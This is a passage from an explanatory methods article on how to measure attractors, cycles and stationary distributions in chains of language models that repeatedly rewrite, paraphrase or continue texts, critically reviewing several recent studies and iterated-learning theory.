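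That idea is plausible, but it rests on only two pairs of models and a visual comparison. Base models also often fail to follow instructions, so a base model told to rephrase a text may do something else, such as continue it. Part of the apparent effect of fine-tuning could then come from the models doing different tasks.

In another experiment, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B worked in the same chain. The attractor was often between the positions for the two models alone, but not always. This is awkward for the linear model. Suppose that models A and B take turns, with positions p_A and p_B and per-step factors φ_A and φ_B. After B's turn, the chain settles at:

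[(1 − φ_B) × p_B + φ_B × (1 − φ_A) × p_A] / (1 − φ_A × φ_B)

This is a weighted average of the two positions. With positions of 2 and 6 and factors of 0.5, the score ends up alternating between 3.3 after A's turn and 4.7 after B's. If both factors are between 0 and 1, the result always lies between the two positions. If a mixed chain ends up outside that range, either the estimates are inaccurate or the score leaves out something that matters, such as a habit in one model's writing that the other reacts to.

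### Newer models

Perez and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Later experiments cover much newer models but measure other things, so their results can't be added directly to the table of strengths.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve the content. They measured the size of each edit as the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the text. At the default temperature, the average edit at step t closely followed this curve:

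0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The size of the edit decayed toward a floor of 0.0070. Each step multiplied the excess above that floor by e^(−0.923), or about 0.40, so the excess halved every three quarters of a step. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 steps on average.

In the linear model, edits do shrink by the same factor as the distance from the attractor. But shrinking edits don't show that texts are approaching a shared attractor, because edits also shrink when each text settles into its own stable version. That is probably what happened here, since the first revision at temperature 0 changed only about 6 per cent of the characters, and the fifty abstracts, which described different research, remained different. Wu and colleagues write of a "model-preferred textual equilibrium", but their measurements show that texts stopped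 changing, not that they became more alike. The good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only ten points.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to whether the rate is constant. In its experiment, five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, paraphrased sentences up to five times in a row, and another model judged whether each version expressed more or less certainty than the original. Most of the change in certainty came at the first step for scientific findings, but it kept accumulating for radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the radiology sentences more certain after one step and 40 per cent after five.

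The model and the instruction were the same, so a single φ for "Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrase" would be wrong for at least one kind of text. The pattern in the scientific sentences is a particular problem for the regression. Suppose that the first step removes half of each text's distance from some value and later steps change nothing. The slope is then 0.5 however long the chain is, and the formula wrongly predicts that more chains would remove the remaining distance. Perez and colleagues checked for this by comparing the distribution of scores after the first step with the distributions at later steps. The scores kept changing in most combinations, but less often under "rephrase", the instruction closest to Belem and colleagues' task.

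Belem and colleagues also found that four of the five models, after rewriting the scientific sentences once, had raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain texts and lowered it in 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones. That would fit an attractor for certainty in newer models, but the percentages of texts that moved don't show its position or strength.

Their result on temperature doesn't match the older one. Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction at higher temperatures when the task was restrictive, whereas Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, the least random setting, distorted certainty more often in every model. Both findings may be right, because the two groups measured different things. Belem and colleagues counted altered sentences after one step, while Perez and colleagues measured the slope of a line after 50 steps and did not score certainty.

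### When a straight line misleads

A regression produces a line whatever the dots look like. In the earlier example with two attractors, source texts that scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 ended at 3, 3, 7 and 7. The best-fitting line is 1 + 0.8 × initial, which gives a position of 5 and a strength of 0.2. The weak single attractor in the table of made-up lines has the same position and strength, but in this example 5 is the boundary that texts move away from.

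The two peaks in the Llama3 chains' positivity scores may have had the same effect, because a line fitted through two groups of dots tends to put the attractor somewhere between them. Llama3-8B's position for positivity was significantly lower than those of four other models, but it could be a point between the two groups rather than one where many texts ended. Looking at the dots before fitting the line would usually reveal the problem.

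The calculated position can even fall outside the rating scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara's five posts differed in emotional intensity. A line fitted to their average ratings at the start and after 100 steps has a slope of 0.46 and puts the attractor at 0.54, but the scale begins at 1. The line fits poorly because one of the most intense posts ended among the calmest, and an estimate from only five points can be far off. Positions are especially unstable when the slope is near 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. With an intercept of 0.5, a slope of 0.90 puts the attractor at 5 and a slope of 0.95 puts it at 10.

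In some chains, the text's length jumps suddenly. In one Mistral-7B chain under "continue", a text about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players had 12 hashtags at step 13 and 283 at step 14. By step 45, it consisted of hashtags with short descriptions. In some runs, the length later dropped back to about its earlier level. A constant φ with noise of a constant size does not produce this behaviour, which looks more like switching between two states.

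Perez and colleagues treated the hashtags as outliers and removed them before calculating the main results. Removing them keeps a few very long texts from dominating the fitted line, but each agent had still received the hashtags and responded to them. The published Mistral-7B attractor for this task therefore describes the cleaned texts rather than the ones the agents passed along.

Chains can also settle into a cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrases tend to alternate between two groups of similar texts. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) reports many short cycles when models repeatedly altered small computer programs. If all runs alternate in sync between scores of 3 and 7, a regression at step 50 might give a strong attractor at 3, and one at step 51 would put it at 7. Scoring the last two steps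 instead of only the last is enough to detect this.

The best general safeguard is to test the line's predictions. Perez and colleagues made a start by estimating each attractor from the first 10 steps and comparing it with the scores after 50. They judged the match by eye from graphs, and one predicted attractor lay outside the plotted range. The scores had generally shifted toward the predicted positions, and the final spread seemed to reflect the predicted strengths. This supports the predicted direction of movement but only weakly supports the predicted strengths, because the final spread also depends on noise.

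A numerical version would be easy to add, since the data are public. If the 10-step slope is 0.6 and the rate is constant, the slope after 50 steps should be 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. A measured slope of 0.4 would show that the pull had weakened. The line also predicts each source text's final score, and these predictions should be more accurate than assuming that every text stays where it was at step 10.

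## How is a chain followed through embedding space?

A single score can miss important changes, as it did when the sweetener texts converged in certainty but not in meaning. An embedding represents the whole text, so it can show changes that nobody thought to score, but its numbers are harder to interpret than a toxicity score.

The procedure starts with an embedding model, a program separate from the models in the chain, which converts every text into a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Scaling each list to length 1 makes it a point on a sphere. The usual measure of similarity between two texts a and b is then the cosine of the angle between them:

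cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

Identical texts have a cosine of 1. If an embedding model spread texts evenly over the sphere, unrelated texts would have a cosine of about 0.

### Four comparisons

A researcher can compare each text with the previous text, the text two steps back, the source text, and the texts at the same step in other chains. The table shows the expected results late in four idealised chains.

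| What the chain does | Previous text | Two steps back | Source text | Chains from other source texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops changing near its own source text | Very high | Very high | High | As low as at the start |
| Stays near an attractor that all chains share | High | High | Levels off | High |
| Alternates between two very different texts | Low | High | Usually alternates | High if the chains are in step, low if not |
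| Wanders in small steps | High | Slightly lower | Falls to the level of unrelated texts | At the level of unrelated texts |

Similarity to the previous text measures the size of each step but not its direction. Suppose neighbouring texts always have a cosine of 0.99. If every step goes the same way, the text's embedding is at right angles to the source text's after about 11 steps. If the steps go in random directions, the cosine with the source text averages 0.99ⁿ after n steps, which is still 0.61 after 50. A chain could also keep taking steps of this size indefinitely while staying near one point.

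Similarity to the text two steps back reveals alternation only if it is higher than similarity to the previous text, because a chain that has stopped changing also scores 1 on the two-step comparison. To find longer cycles, a researcher has to compare every text in the chain with every other.

Similarity to the source text can level off because the chain has settled, or because it has drifted so far that the source text no longer matters. This similarity also doesn't show which direction the chain has moved in. Two texts that each have a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the source text can have any cosine similarity to each other from 0.125 to 1.

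Only the comparison with other chains tests for a shared attractor, and it turns out to be the two-spread test in another form. Let W be the average cosine between runs of the same source text at a given step, and A the average cosine between runs of different source texts. For lists of length 1:

spread between sources = W − A

spread between runs = 1 − W

At step 0, all runs of a source text are identical, so W is 1. Suppose A is 0.2, which makes the spread between sources (W − A) 0.8, and that after 50 steps W is 0.70 and A is 0.65. The spread between sources has fallen to 0.05, while the spread between runs (1 − W) has risen from 0 to 0.30, so the source text hardly matters any more. A high value of A alone wouldn't show this, because the source texts might have been similar to begin with.

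### What does a cosine of 0.8 mean?

Most embedding models place texts in a small part of the sphere, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. If unrelated texts average 0.7 in one model and 0.1 in another, a cosine of 0.8 is a third of the way from unrelated to identical in the first model and more than three quarters of the way in the second.

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) measured this effect with six common embedding models and sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs to which one model gave a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763; for another model, the average was 0.189. People rated about a quarter of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, but the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5 to 84.5 per cent across the models.

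To make cosines from different embedding models comparable, Tacheny calibrates each model with a rising curve that converts a cosine into the average rating people would give. This reduced the average gap between two models' values for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the order in which models rank pairs, which a rising curve can't change. Two models disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the models compared.

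The calibrated scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it. When Tacheny tried two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings. Nearly all the texts in the original test set were single sentences, so the calibration is less certain for a news article or a report. A researcher without suitable rated pairs can at least report the average cosine between unrelated source texts as a baseline.

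### Fifty rewrites of one sentence

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Nicolas Tacheny used calibrated similarity to follow two chains generated by an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 steps at temperature 0.8.

In one chain, the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. Similarity to the previous text stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the source text levelled off near 0.75. Steps of that size in random directions would have brought the second figure close to zero well before step 50, so something kept the texts from drifting further, most likely the instruction to preserve the meaning.

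To locate stable stretches of a chain, Tacheny defines three things. The centre of a group of texts is the average of their embeddings, rescaled to length 1. The dispersion is 1 minus the similarity between the centre and the text least similar to it. A cluster is an unbroken stretch of the chain that meets these conditions:

- each text has a similarity of at least λ to the previous one
- the dispersion stays below ρ, which acts as a radius
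- no more than κ texts in a row violate either condition, and the centre is calculated without them

Tacheny calls the centre of a cluster an attractor. A chain is "contractive" if it eventually stays in one cluster, "oscillatory" if it keeps returning to a few clusters, and "exploratory" if it keeps moving without any stable cluster.

With λ at 0.8 and κ at 2, the number of clusters in the rewriting chain depended on the radius.

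| Radius ρ | Number of clusters | Steps in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0–3, 6–12, 15–17, 20–27, 30–47 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–18, 21–50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–50 |

Tacheny's table does not clearly support the conclusion that the chain converges on an attractor whichever radius is used. At the smallest radius, the last cluster ended at step 47, so the chain was outside every cluster when the experiment stopped. At the largest radius, the only cluster includes the source text, and a chain that never changed a word would have given the same result. The five small clusters had dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, although Tacheny describes the dispersion as steadily decreasing.

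Tacheny also reports only one chain for each instruction. Tacheny mentions preliminary runs but gives no measurements from them, and didn't fix a random seed, so we can't tell how much another run would have differed. With a single source text, even a perfectly stable cluster isn't evidence of a shared attractor.

The sentences themselves kept changing. The last one has 27 words, compared with 11 in the source text, and it changes the connection across "generations" to one across "time zones". A similarity of 0.75 doesn't show that kind of error, so measuring lost or altered facts requires other methods.

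### A cycle that looked like wandering

In Tacheny's other chain, the instruction was to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". Each text's similarity to the previous one mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, its similarity to the source text was mostly below 0.2, and the rule detected no cluster at any radius. Tacheny classifies this chain as exploratory, meaning that each step moves to a new region of meaning.

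In the printed sentences, however, every even-numbered sentence from step 20 to step 50 presents reality or truth as subjective, fluid or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one presents it as fixed, objective or ordered. Near the end, "Chaos reigns supreme" is followed by "Order prevails", and then chaos returns. Some sentences come back almost word for word. Those at steps 14 and 35 both describe reality as an objective truth that exists independently of human perception, and they differ by only a couple of words.

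Similarity to the previous text doesn't reveal this pattern because each sentence comes right after its opposite. The cluster rule also misses it, because a chain that alternates between two very different sentences violates the λ condition at every step, even if the same two sentences recur exactly. The rule can detect oscillation only if the chain spends several steps in each region. Similarity to the text two steps back would be the natural check, but Tacheny didn't calculate it.

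The chain also left music by step 3, and the remaining steps were about consciousness, meaning and reality. This model may tend towards those topics when told to negate things abstractly. An easy test would be to run the same instruction on a sentence about tax returns and see whether the chain reaches the same topics.

Pawel Kaplanski used both kinds of task in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* and gave them different labels. Kaplanski describes repeated paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini as oscillatory and repeated summarising and negating as "absorbing", meaning that the texts collapse into a small region with little variety. To check for two-step cycles, Kaplanski takes the average distance between texts one step apart and subtracts the average distance between texts two steps apart. A positive result indicates a cycle. The two studies used different language models, so both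 sets of labels may be right, but a label like "exploratory" clearly depends on which comparisons the researcher makes.

### Paraphrases that take turns

Two-step cycles in paraphrasing are the subject of *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, by Zhilin Wang, Yafu Li and colleagues. They had eight language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Their measure of periodicity is:

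τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_(M−2))] / (M − 2)

Here Tᵢ is the text after i steps and M is the number of steps. The edit distance d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If every text is identical to the one two steps earlier, τ is 1.

| Model | Periodicity τ for English sentences |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |
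| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |

A high τ doesn't prove a cycle, because a chain that has stopped changing also has a τ of 1. Wang and colleagues deal with this by comparing every text in the chain with every other. Their graphs show a checkerboard pattern, in which the even-numbered texts resemble one another and so do the odd-numbered ones. In one of their examples, the filibuster is called a "safeguard" at step 7, a "protection" at step 8 and a "safeguard" again at step 9. When they asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, the edit distance was 0.33 between texts two steps apart, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

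These cycles are the reverse of the one in Tacheny's negation chain. The wording alternates but the meaning stays much the same, so the embedding barely changes. Wang and colleagues found only a slight alternation when they used embeddings to measure similarity to the source text. To detect both kinds of cycle, a researcher needs to measure both wording and meaning.

Wang and colleagues' method of choosing each paraphrase probably made the cycles stronger. At every step, the model produced ten candidates, and only the most probable one continued the chain. This removes much of the randomness of sampling and brings the chain closer to greedy decoding, where any repeated text locks it into a loop. When they instead picked a candidate at random, or picked the least probable one, the periodicity fell. They recommend the random choice because picking the least probable candidate changed the meaning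 more. The published values of τ are therefore likely to be too high for a chain in which each agent writes one text and passes it on.

Other changes had less effect. The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four similar instructions, alternated between four models, or raised the temperature to 1.5. Translation also showed high periodicity (0.87), but its instruction alternates between English and Chinese, so each text is bound to resemble the one two steps back more than the one before it. That result shows that a round trip changes the text little, not that a model falls into a cycle by itself.

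When the model was also given the text from one step earlier and had to write something different from both, its outputs settled into a three-step cycle. A researcher who looked only two steps back would have missed it.

Gurkan and colleagues based their main measure on exact repeats instead of similarity. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite make 300 successive changes to small programs. The programs were written in a language with only 17 building blocks, and a computer can check whether two of them are exactly the same. They also compared the programs' skeletons, which keep the structure but leave out details such as whether a robot turns left or right. In 87 per cent of chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led to a skeleton that had already occurred.

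Some repetition is inevitable in such a small language, so Gurkan and colleagues also ran chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced random parts of the program. Those chains did not converge to a comparable degree. The language model sampled at temperature 1, and each step accepted the first valid program rather than the most probable of several. Choosing the most probable candidate therefore can't be the only cause of short cycles, although programs are very different from prose.

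### Does a disturbed loop come back?

One way to measure an attractor's strength is to push a settled system away from it and see whether the system returns. Kaplanski's preprint applies this to 30-step loops of GPT-4o-mini. At each step of the main experiment, the model sees the last 12,000 characters of a running transcript and adds a continuation, so the loop is not a transmission chain.

Kaplanski starts three loops from the same text. Two run undisturbed, and the third receives a passage from another loop at a chosen step. The passage serves only as a disturbance, whose size Kaplanski measures in tokens. Kaplanski then embeds the last part of each transcript, reduces each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 10, and sorts the results into 12 clusters. Kaplanski fixed the sorting procedure in advance and applied it to all the loops together, so disturbed and undisturbed loops share the same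 clusters.

The table gives the results for the largest push in this experiment, 400 tokens.

| Event | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| Two undisturbed loops end in different clusters (the stochastic floor) | about 35% |
| A disturbed and an undisturbed loop end in different clusters | about 67% |
| The disturbed loop changes cluster at once and ends outside its original cluster | about 36% |
| The disturbed loop changes cluster at once and ends in the cluster it moved to | about 16% |

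The undisturbed pairs show that the push does not account for the whole 67 per cent. Only about 32 percentage points of it exceed the stochastic floor. The last two rows distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. Many loops moved and then returned, or moved on to somewhere else.

A loop can, however, return to its original cluster without an attractor pulling it back. When the transcript is limited to 12,000 characters, the model eventually can no longer see the inserted passage. When Kaplanski let the model see the whole transcript, the share of loops that ended outside their original cluster rose to about 50 per cent at 400 tokens and to between 75 and 80 per cent at 1,500. Some of the apparent resistance in the main experiment was therefore due to the loss of the inserted passage.

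The stochastic floor also depends on the number of clusters, the length of the loop and the part of the transcript that was embedded, so a floor of 35 per cent can be interpreted only alongside these details. With a single cluster, the floor would be zero. With 12 equally common clusters and loops that ended at random, it would be 92 per cent. When Kaplanski embedded only the final reply instead of the last part of the transcript, the figure in the last row rose from 16 to 27 per cent.

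Right after the push, the embedded text is largely the inserted passage, so its cluster partly reflects the passage rather than the model's reaction to it. In the experiments with the whole transcript, this effect accounted for about half of a puzzling drop in lasting change at very large doses. Most of the drop disappeared when Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps. It would be safer to wait a few steps after the push before deciding where the loop has gone.

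If a researcher replaces the text at step 20 of a transmission chain, nothing from the earlier steps is left, and the rest is a new chain with the replacement as its source text. Kaplanski found that replacing the text in such loops nearly always changed the final cluster, and rightly calls the switch tautological, because the replacement itself is the change. In a variant where the model saw the inserted passage for one step but passed on its own output, only 12 to 32 per cent of loops switched clusters.

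A small disturbance can still be useful in a memoryless chain for choosing a new source text close to the attractor. An experimenter could edit a text from step 40 to raise its score by 2 points, then run both versions many times for 10 more steps. If the average difference in score falls to 0.5, a quarter of it remains, and the per-step factor φ is 0.25^(1/10), or about 0.87. This would also test the regression method's assumption that model-written texts move in the same way as human-written texts with the same score.

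Wang and colleagues did something similar when they edited 5 per cent of the text after every step. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The edits themselves make texts two steps apart less alike, so the figures understate how well the cycle recovers. Because the edits never stopped, the experiment doesn't show how quickly the cycle would recover from a single round of edits.

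### A thousand rounds of conversation

Fifty steps may be too few to see where a slow process leads. The longest runs are in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), in which three copies of a language model talked to one another without a set topic. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, had three conversations of 1,000 rounds each, and most experiments with altered conditions lasted 200 rounds. The agents could see recent messages and retrieve older ones, so these chains are not memoryless either.

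Kong and colleagues made one embedding for every ten rounds and measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the first ten rounds, the previous ten, and the same ten rounds in the other conversations. The distance from the first ten rounds rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. The agents' vocabulary kept growing throughout, even while the embeddings changed little.

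They call this "semantic collapse", but a collapse requires an earlier spread, and a small distance from the start shows only that the conversations didn't go far. Conversations with the same model were also similar to one another, but they had all begun from nearly the same instructions, so their similarity isn't evidence that different starting points converge. The variety of meanings within text samples of equal length is a more direct measure. It fell by 0.020 between the early and late phases, on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038), so the decrease is probably real but very small.

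Kong and colleagues compared these distances with those in human conversation by taking six Reddit threads and having models generate conversations of the same length on the same topics. The human discussions moved an average of 0.14 further from their starting points than the models' did. Six threads is a small sample, but the difference is large relative to the distances in the study.

Kong and colleagues also clustered the embeddings of each model's three conversations. The clusters corresponded more closely to individual conversations than to early or late phases. If all the conversations had ended in the same place, their late parts would have shared a cluster. The clusters were fairly close together, with an average distance of 0.162 between their centres. This looks more like several neighbouring regions, with each conversation tending to stay in its own, than like a single attractor.

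An exponential curve fitted to a conversation's first 50 rounds can roughly predict where the conversation will level off. The average error was 0.060, against typical distances of about 0.19.

### Long texts and broken texts

Text length can create the appearance of convergence. Many researchers embed a long text in pieces and average the results, as Kong and colleagues did with their longest passages. Suppose that any two sentences, whether or not they come from the same text, have an average cosine of c. If each text is an average of m sentences, the cosine between two texts will be about:

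c / [c + (1 − c)/m]

When c is 0.2, two one-sentence texts have a cosine of 0.2, but two ten-sentence texts have a cosine of about 0.71, even though their sentences are no more alike. This is because averaging cancels out what is particular to each sentence and keeps what they all share. Texts can therefore appear to converge because a chain lengthens them, or to diverge because it shortens them.

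Long texts also make individual changes look smaller. If a text's embedding is the average of ten sentence embeddings, each with a cosine of 0 to the others, replacing one sentence with another unrelated one still leaves a cosine of 0.9 between the old and new versions. In a one-sentence text, the same change would reduce the cosine to 0.

Overlap between consecutive samples also raises their similarity. Kaplanski's main measurements use the last 4,000 characters of the transcript, which cover six or seven steps. Two consecutive samples share most of their text, so they would be similar even if the newest reply were about something else. To avoid these effects, a researcher can embed only the new text at each step, compare samples of equal length, and report lengths alongside similarities.

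Incoherent text can distort the measurements in either direction. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, while the average distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. The conversations measured as nearly identical because they all contained strings of unrelated words and fragments. Conversations from a Qwen model that they had trained to produce more varied output moved further apart, because each got stuck repeating different nonsense.

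To check that their distances normally reflect meaning, Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of passages without seeing the distances. The rank correlations between distance and rated similarity were −0.86 and −0.72, where −1 would be perfect agreement. This is good support for using the distances to compare passages that differ a lot. But the pairs came from all the models and conversations pooled, so the check doesn't establish that small changes within a single conversation are meaningful.

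### Plots and the choice of embedding model

Papers often draw a chain as a path on a flat plot, but no flat plot can preserve all the distances between points in hundreds of dimensions. One common method, principal component analysis, keeps the two directions in which the points vary most. In Kaplanski's data, those two directions typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation among short outputs and about 25 per cent for longer samples. Two paths that meet on such a plot may be far apart in the other dimensions.

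Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together. Their plots are useful for spotting groups, but the distance between two groups, or the length of an arrow from one to the other, has no reliable meaning. Kaplanski uses t-SNE only for illustration and does most of the calculations in ten dimensions. Tacheny calculates similarities from the full embeddings, as do Kong and colleagues.

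The choice of embedding model can matter even after calibration, because models sometimes rank text pairs differently by similarity. Tacheny argues that the results for the two chains would hold under any measure that keeps pairs in the same order. This is true of a result such as "similarity to the source text stopped falling", but the cluster rule depends on fixed thresholds. With uncalibrated cosine similarity from one of the embedding models that place texts closer together, more than four fifths of ordinary sentence pairs would pass the λ threshold of 0.8, and even the negation chain might have formed a cluster.

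Repeating the analysis with another embedding model takes little work because the texts already exist. Kaplanski uses three models and counts a loop's tendency to return to earlier regions as robust only if at least two of them place it in the same broad category, such as high or low. Because the categories are coarse, the test can confirm that a loop keeps returning but not any particular distance or rate.

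## Can the distribution that a chain settles into be estimated?

Texts can keep changing after a chain has settled. In the coin-toss example with a single attractor, each run still moves up and down around 5, but the share of runs near each score eventually stays the same. Those constant shares are a stationary distribution, a distribution over texts that one more step leaves unchanged. Besides an attractor's position, it gives the spread of the texts and shows whether they gather in one place or several.

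### A chain with two clusters

Suppose a researcher has used embeddings to sort a chain's texts into two clusters, A and B. The transition matrix gives the probability of each cluster at the next step:

| Current text | Next text in A | Next text in B |
|---|---|---|
| In A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| In B | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At each step, 5 per cent of the runs in A move to B and 2 per cent of the runs in B move to A. The shares stop changing when the two flows are equal:

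0.05 × share in A = 0.02 × share in B

The shares add up to 1, so A's long-run share is 0.02 / (0.05 + 0.02), or about 0.29, and B's is about 0.71. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) make the same calculation in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* for two languages that learners pass down the generations. They also give the second eigenvalue of such a matrix, which here is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. Each step multiplies the difference from the long-run shares by this number, so the difference halves in about 10 steps.

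| Step | Share in A if all runs start in A | Share in A if all runs start in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs before its starting text has almost no effect on the distribution of its current text. The effect never reaches exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a tolerance. It is usually measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. With a tolerance of 0.01, the mixing time in this example is 59 steps.

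A single run that starts in B has a 36 per cent chance of staying there for all of the first 50 steps, and anyone who saw only such a run might think B was the only place the chain could go.

### Chains that never forget their start

If both staying probabilities were 1, no run would change cluster. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives an example with texts made of 0s and 1s, in which each symbol always repeats itself. Every text therefore contains only its first symbol. If 30 per cent of texts start with 0, the share of 0s stays at 30 per cent at every later position, and any other percentage would be just as stable. This system has infinitely many stationary distributions, and which one appears depends only on the share of texts that start with 0.

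Riis's models also differ from the agents in a transmission chain because a program refits them each round. It counts which words follow which in the current collection of texts, generates new text from those counts, then counts again. A word that drops out of the whole collection can't come back, because the next model is built only from the words that remain. In a transmission chain the model stays the same, so it can reintroduce a word that has dropped out of the text.

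Griffiths and Kalish name two conditions under which a chain with a finite number of states has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting state. Every state must be able to reach every other state eventually, and the chain must not be periodic. The repeating symbols break the first condition. The greedy chain that alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" breaks the second. Its stationary distribution gives each sentence a probability of one half, but a chain that starts with "begin" has "begin" at every even step, so the probabilities at each step never approach one half.

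The paraphrasing chains in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* nearly alternate between two clusters of texts. If each cluster led to the other 90 per cent of the time, the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix would be 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. The difference between the distributions at odd and even steps would halve about every three steps, so the chain would still settle into a single distribution.

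### What theory promises for language models

A language model gives every token some probability, however small. If the software samples from all tokens and limits the length of the output, the number of possible texts is finite, and any text can follow any other in one step. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, and for all chains with that model and instruction, the source text eventually stops affecting which texts are likely to appear.

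However, many experimenters use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. This makes most steps from one text to another impossible. A chain might still reach every text by passing through others, but it might also enter a group of texts that it can never leave. Geng and colleagues used top-p sampling and therefore say that neither condition is guaranteed.

Even a chain that is guaranteed to forget its starting text can take a long time to do so. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that a model writing one token after another has exactly one stationary distribution. Each step of their chain adds a token instead of rewriting a text, but the same caution about time applies to transmission chains. They trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. It reached its stationary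 distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

A chain that rephrases texts probably loses its original topic even more slowly. If each step is instructed to preserve the meaning, a complaint about Vietnam is very unlikely to turn into a soup recipe at any given step. If 100 runs of 50 steps contain no change of topic in their 5,000 steps, the chance of a change is below about 0.0006 per step, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, half the runs would keep their topic for more than 1,100 steps.

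In practice, each topic can have its own distribution that stays stable throughout the observed run. Certainty or length may settle within a topic long before the topic changes. A claim that a chain has reached its stationary distribution therefore needs to specify the text property and the range of source texts it covers.

### Learners who converge on their beliefs

A stationary distribution describes what a chain does. Some researchers have gone further and interpreted it as a record of what the agents believe, an idea that comes from the theory of iterated learning. In iterated learning, each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner has the same prior, which gives a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. After seeing data d, the learner updates the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

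p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, called the posterior, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, if the chain meets the two conditions, the hypotheses of late learners follow the prior, whatever the first learner saw.

The prior is the chain's stationary distribution because if one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the next learner's does too. Suppose a learner's hypothesis h follows the prior and the learner then produces data d, so each pair of hypothesis and data has probability p(h) × p(d | h). The next learner sees only the data and draws a hypothesis from the posterior, which is the same distribution that hypotheses have among the pairs with those data. The new hypothesis therefore also follows the prior.

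The result depends on learners choosing a language at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose there are two languages, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, and each learner hears one word, which points to the speaker's language 90 per cent of the time. Learners then switch from the first language to the second about 12 per cent of the time and from the second to the first about 28 per cent of the time, so the first language's share settles at 0.7, the same as its prior.

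Learners who always choose the most probable language would choose the one the word indicates. Each language would lose 10 per cent of its learners to the other per generation, and the shares would end at 50:50. If the word were right only 60 per cent of the time, these learners would choose the first language whatever they heard. The same prior can therefore give the first language a final share of 50 or 100 per cent, depending on how reliable the word is. Griffiths and Kalish likewise find that the outcome for such learners depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as the prior.

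Chains also take longer to converge when there is more to learn. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports a proof that, for Bayesian learners of n yes-or-no features of a language, convergence takes at most on the order of n log n generations. Going from 10 features to 100 multiplies that limit by 20.

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, apply the theory to Bartlett's kind of experiment. Suppose people see a fish, then reconstruct its width by combining a blurred impression with their expectations. The chain then follows the linear model, with the attractor at the average of the prior and a per-step factor of:

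φ = 1 / (1 + σₓ² / σ₀²)

Here σₓ² is the variance of the blur and σ₀² is the variance of the prior. More blur makes people rely more on their expectations, so the chain converges faster. Four experiments with people supported the model's predictions.

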